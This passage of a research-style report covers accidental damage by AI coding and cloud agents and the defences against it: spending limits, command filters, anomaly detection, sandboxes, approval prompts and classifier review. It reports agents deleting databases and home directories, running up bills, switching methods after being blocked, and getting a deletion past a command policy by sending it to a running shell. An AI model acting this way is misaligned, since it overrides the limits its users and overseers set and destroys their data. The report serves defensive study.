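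Lichtenberg (2026) reports a smaller case in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing company Maxio, discovered the waste while out at dinner. Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, explains that Jenkins had given the agent a prepaid balance that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. Although it looked like a budget, the balance didn't limit the agent's spending.

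The most serious case is harder to check. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a story from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. An unnamed financial company used an agent to correct its ledger. The agent found an empty value that its formatting tool couldn't handle and kept trying to fix the record. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

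That is about $3.33 per call, with a call every quarter of a second. At $3 per million tokens, each call would have needed more than a million tokens of input. The figures are possible if the agent used expensive services and made many calls in parallel, but the account doesn't include those details.

Some reports have even less support. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, says that one prompt to Codex led to 826 additional tasks, but nobody has confirmed this. These cases show that agents can run up large bills by accident, and at least one seems to have disrupted a business. Other cases may go unreported, because companies have little reason to publicise an embarrassing bill, especially if the provider agrees to reduce it.

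### Why billing alerts arrive late

Cloud customers can ask for an alert when spending passes a certain amount, but the alert is delayed because the provider first has to collect usage records from many services, apply prices and add up the total. In *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, InfoQ's article on the DN42 case, Wiggers reports practitioners' warning that billing runs about a day behind.

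This delay is expensive when an agent spends quickly, though it matters little when a person forgets to turn off one small server. The DN42 agent spent an average of about $272 an hour over 24 hours. At that rate, it would have passed a $100 threshold after 22 minutes, but an alert based on day-old data would have arrived when the bill was above $6,500.

A budget alert doesn't stop spending unless someone has connected it to a program that can, and even a spending cap may fail. Morales, writing for Tom's Hardware, describes a Google Cloud customer who received an $18,000 bill despite a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap, after an attacker found a forgotten key. No agent was responsible, but an agent that sent requests as quickly could presumably exceed the same cap.

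The harness can stop spending on model calls much sooner, because it can count the tokens after each call. Before creating servers, a program can calculate their hourly cost from the number requested and the price of each, and refuse the request without waiting for a bill.

### Limits on turns, tokens and money

Zhang and colleagues tested four limits that the harness checks before each model call: the size of the prompt, its growth since the previous call, the number of tool calls, and the money spent so far. All three versions they tested, from strict to relaxed, stopped all 41 recorded attacks. This is a fairly easy test, because a recorded attack can't adapt to the limits.

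The harder problem is to avoid stopping useful work. The middle version allowed only five turns of tool use in a row, so it interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. A revised turn limit, which depended on how fast the history was growing, interrupted none of them, but the $0.10 spending limit still stopped seven. In another test, the same spending limit stopped nine of 24 tasks, each after nine of its ten steps, so the owner paid for nearly all the work and got no finished result. That is a good reason to base a spending limit on what similar tasks normally cost.

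Such limits are uncommon in the software that connects tools to agents. Zhang and colleagues read the code of 95 randomly chosen public projects of this type. Only 17 contained any of the four kinds of limit, and only one limited cost. Some owners may set limits elsewhere, which the code wouldn't show. The researchers reported the risk to the maintainers of one widely used toolkit, who replied that the application running the agent should control what goes back into the prompt. That seems right, because only this application has the whole conversation and the user's budget.

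Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, propose a stricter design:

1. Trusted software outside the model divides the task into fixed subtasks. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't create new ones.
2. Each subtask receives a token budget once, based on ordinary runs of similar tasks. Restarting or renaming the subtask doesn't renew the budget.
3. Every model call goes through a gateway, which sets aside the largest amount the call could use. After the call, the gateway charges the actual amount and returns the rest.
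4. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the software freezes it. The agent may get another chance, paid for from a shared reserve that never refills.

Unlike with Jenkins's prepaid balance, no failure here can make more money available. The software also checks the company's own records, rather than the agent's report, to see whether a subtask is complete.

The researchers tested the design on simulated customer-service tasks, including airline bookings and telephone support. Without any attack, it had almost no effect on total token use, and the success rate was the same with one model and slightly higher with the other. They then added three kinds of trouble. These are the results for Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest level of each:

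| Trouble | Tokens per task without the limits | Tokens per task with the limits | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Padding added to up to four results | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

The design worked best against very large results. It saved only 5% with timeout errors, which most resemble an accidental retry loop. But the test used only four errors, too few to create a runaway loop, so it is weak evidence of what would happen after 400. The fixed total should help much more in a loop that long.

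Under attack, agents completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the reserve, but only 21% to 31% without it. A system that stops at the first limit would therefore be safe but would often fail to finish its tasks.

The design works best for tasks whose results software can check, such as a refund that appears in the company's records. It would be much harder to apply to an open-ended request like "improve this codebase".

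### Circuit breakers, expiry dates and separate accounts

A circuit breaker stops requests to a service that keeps failing. After five failures in a row, for example, it might reject all requests for a minute and then let one through as a test. In the database example, a breaker would block most of the 64 queries and give the database time to recover. *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget* (Bertram, 2026) recommends a breaker for each tool, along with a limit on the agent's steps and a token cap at the gateway.

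An ordinary circuit breaker responds only to failures, so it wouldn't have stopped the DN42 agent, which apparently succeeded each time it created another copy of its system. Stopping that loop required a limit on how many servers the agent could create, or on their total cost per hour.

Expiry dates help clean up resources the agent leaves behind. When the agent creates a test server, the harness can label it with a deletion time, such as eight hours later, and a separate program can delete it then. The program has to run outside the agent, or it may stop when the agent does. Expiry dates suit only disposable resources, because automatically deleting a database that someone has started to use would save money but lose their data.

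A separate cloud account for agents usually has its own quotas, so if an agent fills that account with servers, the company's website can still get more servers in the production account. The company still has to pay for the agent's servers, so the agents' account also needs low quotas. A quota blocks the first request that exceeds it, while a billing alert might not arrive until a day later.

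## Why signature-based defences miss the damage

A signature-based defence compares files, commands or network traffic with a list of known bad patterns, and blocks or reports whatever matches. This works well against a virus that has already infected thousands of computers, but much less well when an agent deletes the wrong folder, because the deletion looks like ordinary work by the person who started the agent.

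### How signatures work

In antivirus software, a signature is a fingerprint of a known malicious file. According to *How antivirus software works*, it can be a series of bytes from the file or a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. *Body-based Signature Content Format*, part of the documentation for the free antivirus program ClamAV, describes signatures with wildcards for the parts that vary. For instance, the pattern `64??61` matches any three bytes that start with 64 and end with 61.

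Intrusion detection applies the same idea to events. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as monitoring a computer system or network for signs of possible incidents. Software on a single machine might monitor that machine's logs, running programs, file changes and settings.

Command filters apply signatures to an agent's shell commands. Before running a command, the harness compares its text with a list of patterns, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Zhong and colleagues counted the default rules in six harnesses:

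| Harness | Default filter rules |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | about 150 |
| VS Code Copilot | 122 |
| Codex | 120 |
| Gemini CLI | 75 |
| OpenCode | 10 |
| Cursor | none |

Some rules let safe commands through without a prompt, so a longer list doesn't necessarily block more. The lists are also complicated to maintain, with Copilot's rules taking up 5,600 lines of code and Codex's 4,700.

These defences all depend on harm having a recognisable form that somebody has already recorded and that harmless activity rarely shares. Malware often meets these conditions because criminals may send the same program to thousands of victims.

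### Why an accident has no signature

The request that deleted PocketOS's database came from a real customer's computer through a common program and carried a valid token, so nothing in it would have matched a list of known attacks.

Wasteful actions can look just as normal. In a case collected by Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud resources for a development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and duplicated several other services, all requests that a large company might have sent on purpose. The developer found out six months later, from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30.

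NIST noted in 2007 that many security incidents aren't malicious, and gave the example of a user who enters the wrong address and tries to connect to somebody else's system. That address is valid for other users, so there is no pattern to add to a list of signatures.

### What the text of a command leaves out

A command filter has a more basic problem, which is that the text of a command doesn't determine its effect.

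Many different commands can have the same effect. The Gemini agent, for instance, destroyed a user's files using only move commands. An agent can also write a new program for almost any job, so a list of dangerous commands can never be complete.

The same command can also have different effects depending on where it runs. For example, `terraform destroy` can delete either unwanted duplicates or the live system.

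A command's effect depends on both its text and the state of the machine, but a signature-based filter checks only the text. If the same command is harmless in one state and disastrous in another, the filter will either block the harmless use or allow the disastrous one. Adding more rules of the same kind can't fix this, because the text is identical in both cases.

Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`. Many software projects include a script with this name, usually to install something. One project's script might copy a few files, while another's might first empty a folder to get a clean start. The command is the same in both cases, so a user who has to approve it faces much the same problem as the filter. The researchers found that uninformative approval prompts were a cause in 31 of their 290 reports.

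### Guardrail failures in 290 reports

The harness contributed to 218 of the 290 reports. In 147 of these, at least one of its guardrails failed:

| Guardrail failure | Reports |
|---|---|
| Shell commands fell outside the policies on built-in tools | 77 |
| A filter judged a command by its text and missed its effect | 52 |
| A sandbox didn't fit the work | 41 |

The rows add up to 170 because some reports involve several failures. The 52 reports also don't show how often filters fail. When a filter correctly blocks a command, the user has no reason to file a complaint, so the collection contains hardly any successes.

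The sandboxes often blocked legitimate work, such as running tests, but didn't protect the files inside their boundary. When a command failed in the sandbox, some harnesses offered to rerun it outside, and repeated offers led users to turn the sandbox off.

Zhong and colleagues also identified rigid policies, meaning rules fixed before anyone knew what the task would need, as a cause in 130 reports. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let agents change any file in the project by default, and some agents used this access to discard uncommitted work. Stricter rules can also lead to damage. Cursor's delete protection could not be turned off for only some files, so one user who wanted the agent to remove duplicates turned it off entirely. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

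### What behaviour-based detection can add

Behaviour-based detection looks for activity that is unusual for a particular user, machine or account. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calls this anomaly detection. Its advantage is that it could catch misuse of legitimate permissions, which is hard to describe in a rule. Cloud providers already offer versions of it. AWS's activity log, for example, can record a special event when an account's control-plane requests differ significantly from their usual pattern (AWS, *Working with CloudTrail log files*).

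Several warning signs could be useful for accidents, though each also appears in ordinary work:

| Warning sign | Accident it fits | Ordinary work that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Mass deletion | 48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds | Clearing out old build files |
| Unusual speed | Repeated creation of cloud servers | Almost any agent session |
| First use of a token for a new purpose | A token for web domains deletes PocketOS's volume | A developer starts a new project |
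| Deletion of backups | The losses at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club | Removing expired backups |

Speed is probably the weakest of these. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) recorded an agent's operating-system activity in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*. In ten seconds, the agent went through its loop five times and the system launched 64 programs, while the developer saw a single response. An alarm for inhuman speed would go off constantly during ordinary use, and it would have missed the PocketOS deletion, which took only one request.

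The token is a better clue in that case, because its first use to delete a volume would have stood out to software that recorded what each token normally did.

Normal behaviour is difficult to establish for an agent. Hernández and Lo Prete, of the security company Sysdig, point out that an ordinary program's code limits what it can do, whereas an agent's behaviour changes with every prompt. VentureBeat (2026) reviewed the products that major security companies announced around that year's RSA Conference and found that none included a ready-made baseline of normal agent behaviour.

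Harmless agents also set off alarms meant for intruders. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examines one week of June data from customers' Windows machines. Rules against the theft of passwords and other credentials made up 56.2% of the blocks, counted by machine. In one case, Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a method that intruders also favour. The security software blocked it several times. After about ten minutes, the agent switched to a second method, and the software blocked that too.

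Sophos observes that switching methods in this way used to distinguish a human attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely. It has relaxed one rule, more than five years old, because agents happen to format some commands the way attackers once did. But it argues that other rules should stay, such as the one that stopped Cursor from adding a script to the Windows startup folder. This seems sensible, since an unwanted startup program is a problem whoever installs it. Sophos doesn't report how many agent sessions ran without an alarm, so we can't calculate a false alarm rate from its figures.

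### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a company's staff and agents run one million commands a day, and ten of them are destructive. The detector catches 99% of the destructive commands and raises a false alarm for only 0.1% of the others:

Real alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

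Only about 1% of the alarms are real. Someone who spent one minute on each would need almost 17 hours to check a day's alarms.

Catching the last 1% of destructive commands would barely change this result, so nearly everything depends on the false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
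| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

Judging the detector by its 99% detection rate while ignoring how rare destructive commands are is an example of the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson considered a similar case, a small office with one million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be real. If the detector caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of alarms would still be real.

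Axelsson also considered how many false alarms people will tolerate. Nobody had studied this in computer security, but research on control rooms, such as those in power stations and paper mills, suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. By that standard, even the last row of the table has too many false alarms.

The detector would raise fewer false alarms if it watched only the actions that can do lasting harm. Suppose that 1,000 of the million commands delete a backup or a storage volume, and that five of the ten destructive commands are among them. With the same error rates, the company would get about one false alarm and five real ones a day, few enough that somebody might read them. The false alarm rate would probably be higher in practice, because deleting an old backup looks a lot like deleting the wrong one. The detector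 would also miss the other five destructive commands.

### When the loss takes nine seconds

A correct alarm can also come too late. AWS says its activity log, CloudTrail, typically delivers records within about five minutes of a request, on average, but doesn't guarantee this. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured an average delay of about two and a half minutes in one company's accounts. About 99% of records arrived within just over five minutes, but the slowest took more than 16 hours.

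PocketOS used a different provider, but with a similar delay, an alarm would have come too late to stop the nine-second deletion. The script that deleted 48,000 files would also have finished before the average record arrived.

Late alarms are more useful against slow damage. At the DN42 agent's average rate of spending, an alarm after five minutes would have come when the bill was about $23. A late alarm can also help if the owner can still cancel a deletion, as Railway's customers can during its 48-hour delay.

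Software on the machine itself can act sooner. Sophos's product blocks some actions as they happen, and a harness can check a command before running it. But each false alarm would then interrupt somebody's work, which would happen 1,000 times a day in the example above. Each time, the agent could also respond to the block by trying something else.

### Telling an agent's actions from a person's

Investigators could judge an alarm more easily if they knew whether a person or an agent had acted, but *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that systems often log an agent's request the same way as a user's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

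One way to tell an agent's actions from a user's is to check which program started which. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat that a browser opened by an agent looks the same in most logs as one opened by its user. But the chain of programs leads back to the agent's app in the first case and to the desktop in the second.

A rule that looks only at behaviour cannot separate an AI agent from an ordinary program that behaves identically. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested such rules in a small experiment on a Windows computer, with 12 simple agents and nine ordinary workloads. Some of the ordinary programs were "behavioural twins", which did exactly what an agent did but connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. The paper's own detector, which also checked which service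 the program was using, flagged none of them. It found every agent in most of its runs, although only about one scan in three caught an agent that ran intermittently.

Providers have begun to label agents' activity. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) found that GitHub's audit log can mark an event as the work of an AI agent and link it to the session that produced it. AWS labels requests that pass through the connections it manages for agents, but not requests an agent makes by running a shell command with the developer's credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends credentials that identify both the person and the agent in every request.

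A software engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said of agents and people, "It will be futile to try and determine the differences between them," and recommended investigating unusual activity whoever is behind it. This is good advice for an alarm about a deleted backup, which somebody should check in any case. But labelling activity as agent or human is still useful for a company that wants stricter rules for agents than for its staff, or that needs to find out afterwards what went wrong.

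The agent's own records can help investigators judge whether the user ordered an action, the agent inferred it from an unclear request, or the agent started it on its own. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the OpenClaw agent, found that investigators can often follow the chain from a user's request through the model's written reasoning to the tool call, but the evidence doesn't always show which of the three happened.

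### What signatures still do well

Checking signatures takes little compute. A filter can compare a command with a list almost instantly, before the command runs, so it can stop a listed command however quickly the damage would have happened. Axelsson credits signatures with promptly and efficiently detecting known attacks and violations that are easy to write down as rules.

Some accidents are easy to describe in a rule. The command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` deletes the user's entire home directory, which almost nobody wants to do. A rule against this would rarely cause a false alarm and could have saved that user's files.

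Accidents are easier to catch than attacks in one respect. Attackers often alter their programs to avoid known signatures, but an agent that makes an honest mistake isn't trying to hide it. A short blocklist of obvious errors could therefore stay useful for years. It would be less reliable against an overeager agent, which may try to get around the block.

A simple rule can also warn of danger before an agent does anything. Hernández and Lo Prete check whether an agent is started with options that turn off its safety controls, and they consider this the easiest of their alarms to act on. The situation is common, since automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. But at a company where most developers use these options every day, the alarm would go off so often that people would soon ignore it.

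A rule against `rm -rf "$HOME"` might have prevented some of the deletions in July 2026, if the filter still ran in full-access mode. It would also block the same command when `$HOME` points to an empty test folder. That seems acceptable, because a developer can approve a harmless clean-up in a few seconds but may never recover a deleted home directory.

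## Limiting what an agent can reach and delete

The token that PocketOS's agent found was for managing web domains. If it had allowed nothing else, Railway would have rejected the deletion, however badly the agent had reasoned. Such a restriction follows the principle of least privilege, which gives every person and program only the rights its task requires.

Few agents work this way, partly because it is hard to know in advance which files and services a task will need, so users also rely on written rules, approval prompts and automatic review. A written rule works only if the model obeys it, an approval prompt only if somebody reads it, and automatic review only if a second model judges the action correctly. Permissions, sandboxes and deletion locks can still work when the model disobeys and nobody is paying attention.

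### Written rules and further training

A rule such as "never delete files outside this project" takes a minute to write and doesn't slow anyone down. It can work well, as OpenAI's confirmation policy did in the workplace tests. But a rule alone can't prevent a deletion if the model ignores it or loses it when the harness compacts the session.

OpenAI relied partly on instructions when it responded to the home-directory deletions of July 2026. Slashdot quotes Thibault Sottiaux as writing that the deletions were "of course not how we want the system to behave", even for users who had turned the safeguards off. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was updating its developer documentation, steering users towards safer permission modes and adding safeguards.

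Daily News reports that by August OpenAI had told Codex not to reuse system variables, strengthened the automated checks on high-risk deletion commands, and trained its models further to avoid destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) describes the check as verifying the target of any deletion command before it runs. Both accounts are second-hand, so it isn't clear whether the check covers every deletion or only high-risk ones.

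The check is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it can still work after the model has made its mistake. Further training should help too, but it probably won't solve the problem completely. OpenAI had already trained an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to avoid destroying data, and warned that simple requests like "clean the folder" can hide dangerous operations.

These changes also target one kind of accident. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the Codex user lasertiger reports a different kind, with the newer GPT-6 Sol. The user says that a request to reboot a server ended with damage to systemd, the program that starts and supervises a Linux machine's services, and cost more than $10,000. This is one person's account, but checking what a deletion targets wouldn't necessarily prevent such damage.

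### Why people approve dangerous commands

Codex asks for approval before it edits files outside the project or runs a command that needs the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It always asks before using an outside tool labeled "destructive", but this helps only if the tool's maker has applied the label.

A careful user can stop almost any action at the approval prompt, but few people stay careful through hundreds of prompts in a session. Zhong and colleagues found that the user's review was a factor in 105 of their 290 reports. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, so at least six involved both.

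When nearly every permission prompt turns out to be harmless, people stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they seem willing to object when they can see what they are agreeing to.

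Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Once in each session, the text of a normal prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so people working on their own files might reject more dangerous commands. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because even testers who had seen few prompts approved most of the dangerous commands.

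Many users write rules to reduce approval prompts, and these rules can be much broader than they look. A rule that allows every command starting with `python` also allows a Python program that deletes the home directory. Anthropic found that such rules are common, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports them among "a sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts turned off.

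### Showing the target instead of the command

A prompt that reads "Delete /Users/anna, including Documents and Desktop" is more useful than one that shows `rm -rf "$HOME"`, because the user can see which folder will be deleted. In the July deletions, that depended on whether the variable still had its temporary value. The harness can often identify the folder by expanding the variable in the same shell that will run the command and checking where any links lead. The user then doesn't need to know how shells treat tildes or quotation marks, and might quickly notice the mistake.

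The same applies in the cloud. Railway knew which project and environment PocketOS's volume belonged to, so it could have shown a person that information before deleting anything.

A harness can't always tell in advance which files a script will access, because the script may choose them while it runs. Zhong and colleagues built a Linux filesystem, YoloFS, that asks the user when a program tries to access a file. Suppose a command that looks harmless starts a script that tries to read Anna's private key. YoloFS blocks the attempt and shows her the path and the operation. If she refuses and chooses not to be asked again, the rule applies to that path for every program.

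On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS matched the normal success rate of 99% while asking the user fewer questions, partly because YoloFS holds changes back so the user can review them together at the end. YoloFS protects only files on the machine, so it can't check a request to delete a cloud database, but it could stop the agent from reading the file that contains the token.

### Review by a second model

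Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. Simple reads, and edits to project files with the built-in tools, skip the classifier. Shell commands and most other actions go through a quick first stage that errs towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a slower second stage, which reasons about the action before deciding. Anthropic found that, on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

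The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It has to judge whether the user authorised the action, not just whether the action would help. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block this because the job might belong to somebody else.

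In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

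In Anthropic's later experiment, auto mode did far better than the human testers, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%).

Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

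OpenAI's Auto-review judges only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside the company:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

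The user would have faced 720 prompts under manual approval instead of three. Auto-review caught 90.3% of invented examples of overeager behaviour, but it doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so it can't protect uncommitted work in the project folder.

Automatic review uses some extra computation and occasionally blocks harmless work. At Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4%, it would wrongly block about one call in a run of 300 tool calls, and the agent can usually find another route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

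Neither company treats its reviewer as a guarantee, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. People caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in one experiment, but an engineer who sets aside ten minutes to read one database change is much more likely to catch a problem than someone answering a fiftieth prompt.

### What a sandbox enforces

The operating system enforces a sandbox's boundary no matter which program requests access. Codex's default sandbox lets the agent read files, run local commands and edit files in one chosen area, but blocks network access. A command run there to delete the home directory fails, whether it came from a bad variable, a missing quotation mark or a misunderstanding. PocketOS's agent couldn't have reached Railway from inside such a sandbox.

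Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, measured how much difference such settings make. They listed 599 security-relevant outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file. For 13 configurations of Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, they worked out the smallest combination of agent, user and any reviewing model that could bring about each outcome.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Outcomes the agent can achieve alone |
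|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 |
| OpenCode, Build mode | 537 | 537 |
| OpenCode, Plan mode | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 |

When Codex asks for approval, 279 of the 597 possible outcomes require both the agent and the user. The average number of participants is therefore:

(318 × 1 + 279 × 2) ÷ 597 ≈ 1.47

In full-access mode it is exactly 1. Full access makes almost nothing new possible. It mostly lets the agent do alone what it could already do with permission.

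The name of a mode can also be misleading. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the built-in editing tools but leaves the agent a shell, so the agent can still do everything it can do in Build mode. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, which reduces the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

The researchers also found that checking requests is less reliable than enforcing a boundary. Codex's command policy detected a forced deletion, but not when the agent sent the same command to a shell that was already running. This let the agent delete files inside the project without a reviewer, although the sandbox still blocked the deletion outside it. Chen and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI in September 2026.

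*AuthorityLens* counts a reviewer who approves everything as a full participant, so an average of 1.47 probably overstates the protection. It also measures what agents can do rather than what their tasks need. As a rough guide to that need, about 93% of OpenAI's 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox, so most of the extra authority in full-access mode would have gone unused most of the time.

A sandbox also gives no protection once a frustrated user turns it off. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user says the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts. The user turned on full access and later found that about 240 GB had disappeared from the D: drive. If the sandbox had been slightly looser and the user had left it on, it might have prevented most of this loss.

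### Limits in the cloud account

If an agent can use the network and has a valid token, a sandbox on the user's laptop can't control what the cloud provider does with its requests. The cloud account therefore needs limits of its own. Any of these might have helped PocketOS:

| Measure | What it would have done | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Token limited to changing domains | Made Railway refuse the deletion | The provider doesn't offer such tokens |
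| Short-lived token | Left only an expired token in the file | The agent acts before the token expires |
| Deletion protection | Blocked the deletion until somebody removed the lock | The same token can remove the lock |
| Delayed deletion | Kept the data recoverable for a set time | Nobody notices in time |
| Two-person approval | Made the request wait for a colleague | The colleague approves without reading |
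| Separate production account | Kept staging credentials away from live data | The agent can read both sets of credentials |

Railway has adopted some of these measures since the PocketOS deletion. According to Abdelwahab, it has extended its 48-hour delay to volumes deleted through the API and now also delays the deletion of their backups, so the backups should still exist when the owner needs them. In August, Railway let customers cancel the pending deletion of a storage bucket, which also holds files (Railway's *Changelog #0303* (2026)).

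The delay only postpones the loss. Wiping a volume still deletes all its backups, according to Railway's *Backups*. A company that doesn't notice the accident within two days, perhaps because it happened at the start of a long weekend, needs an independent copy to recover its data.

Railway's tokens have changed less. Railway's *Public API* still lists no token that customers can create in the dashboard and restrict to certain operations, so Crane's complaint seems to hold for ordinary tokens.

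Railway's own connection for agents lets the user choose which projects the agent may reach. It uses short-lived tokens, so it leaves no permanent token on the user's disk, but the owner still has to find and revoke any older ones.

In August 2026, Railway began testing access groups, which let large customers decide which members can see which projects. Administrators keep access to everything. At a small company, the founder is usually the administrator and may also be the person running the agent, so these groups would do little to limit what the agent can reach.

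Some other hosting providers divide permissions more finely. Heroku (2026) now lets all its team customers grant separate rights to view, deploy, operate and manage each app. An agent that only releases new versions of an app could have an account that can deploy the app but not manage it.

Snowflake, which stores companies' data, can limit the rights an agent inherits from its user. Its *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) describes a ceiling that applies only while an agent is acting for a user. The agent gets only the rights that both the user's role and the ceiling allow. If an analyst can read and delete sales records but the ceiling permits only reading, the agent can only read them, while the analyst can still delete them. This suits agents well because people keep the rights they need for their own work.

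Many cloud databases have a simpler safeguard called deletion protection, which makes the provider refuse every deletion request until someone turns it off. This stops an agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy. It is less useful against an overeager agent, which may read the refusal, turn off the protection and try again. Permission to turn it off should therefore belong to a different account, with credentials the agent can't read.

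Two-person approval applies the same idea through an organisation's rules. Banks, for example, have long required one employee to request a payment and another to approve it. This works only if the approver is independent. If an agent can start a second agent with the same rights and have it approve the request, the approval provides no real check. Chen and colleagues found that agents started by Codex inherited the original agent's authority.

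### Whether limits remove the benefit

People use agents to avoid doing every step themselves, so an agent that asks for approval of every command is hardly worth having. A developer who answered 200 prompts a day, at five seconds each, would spend about 69 hours on them over a year of 250 working days. Anthropic's experiment suggests that most dangerous commands would still get through.

The objection is much weaker against limits on the few irreversible actions. If a company deletes a production database four times a year and a colleague takes 15 minutes to check each request, the checks take an hour a year. A 48-hour delay is even less of a burden because it interrupts nobody.

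Some useful work needs broad rights. An agent moving a live database to a new server, for example, needs write access to production. The owner can still give it a token that expires after the move and doesn't let it delete the old database, then delete that database personally once the new one has worked for a week.

Setting up these controls takes time, and small companies often have neither a security engineer nor a second person to approve anything, so they depend more on their providers' defaults than large companies do. Railway's delay now protects customers even if they don't know about it, but they have to know to ask for a narrower token.

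## Undoing an agent's changes

Even an agent with tightly limited permissions has to change something to be useful, and some of its changes will be mistakes. If the user can undo them easily, the agent needs fewer restrictions. A user can restore a file's old name in a few seconds but can't take back an email that a customer has already read.

### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes:

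| Class | Examples | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file, querying a database | No need, because nothing has changed |
| Reversible | Creating a file, setting a flag | Take the exact opposite action, such as deleting the new file |
| Compensable | Sending an email, booking a ticket | Make up for it, for example with a correction or a cancellation fee |
| Irreversible | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data | Impossible, or far too expensive |

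Programmers normally call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, but here the word covers only actions that change nothing.

An opposite action doesn't always restore what was there. Deleting a new file undoes its creation, but creating a new `thesis.docx` doesn't bring back the text of the deleted one. A deletion can be reversed only if the contents are still stored somewhere.

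A rollback leaves the system as though the agent had never acted, while compensation is a second action that repairs the effects of the first. A customer who is sent a corrected invoice has still seen the wrong one, and may have paid it. If a task had several steps, the order of the repairs also matters. An agent that created a private network and then put a server in it usually has to delete the server before the network.

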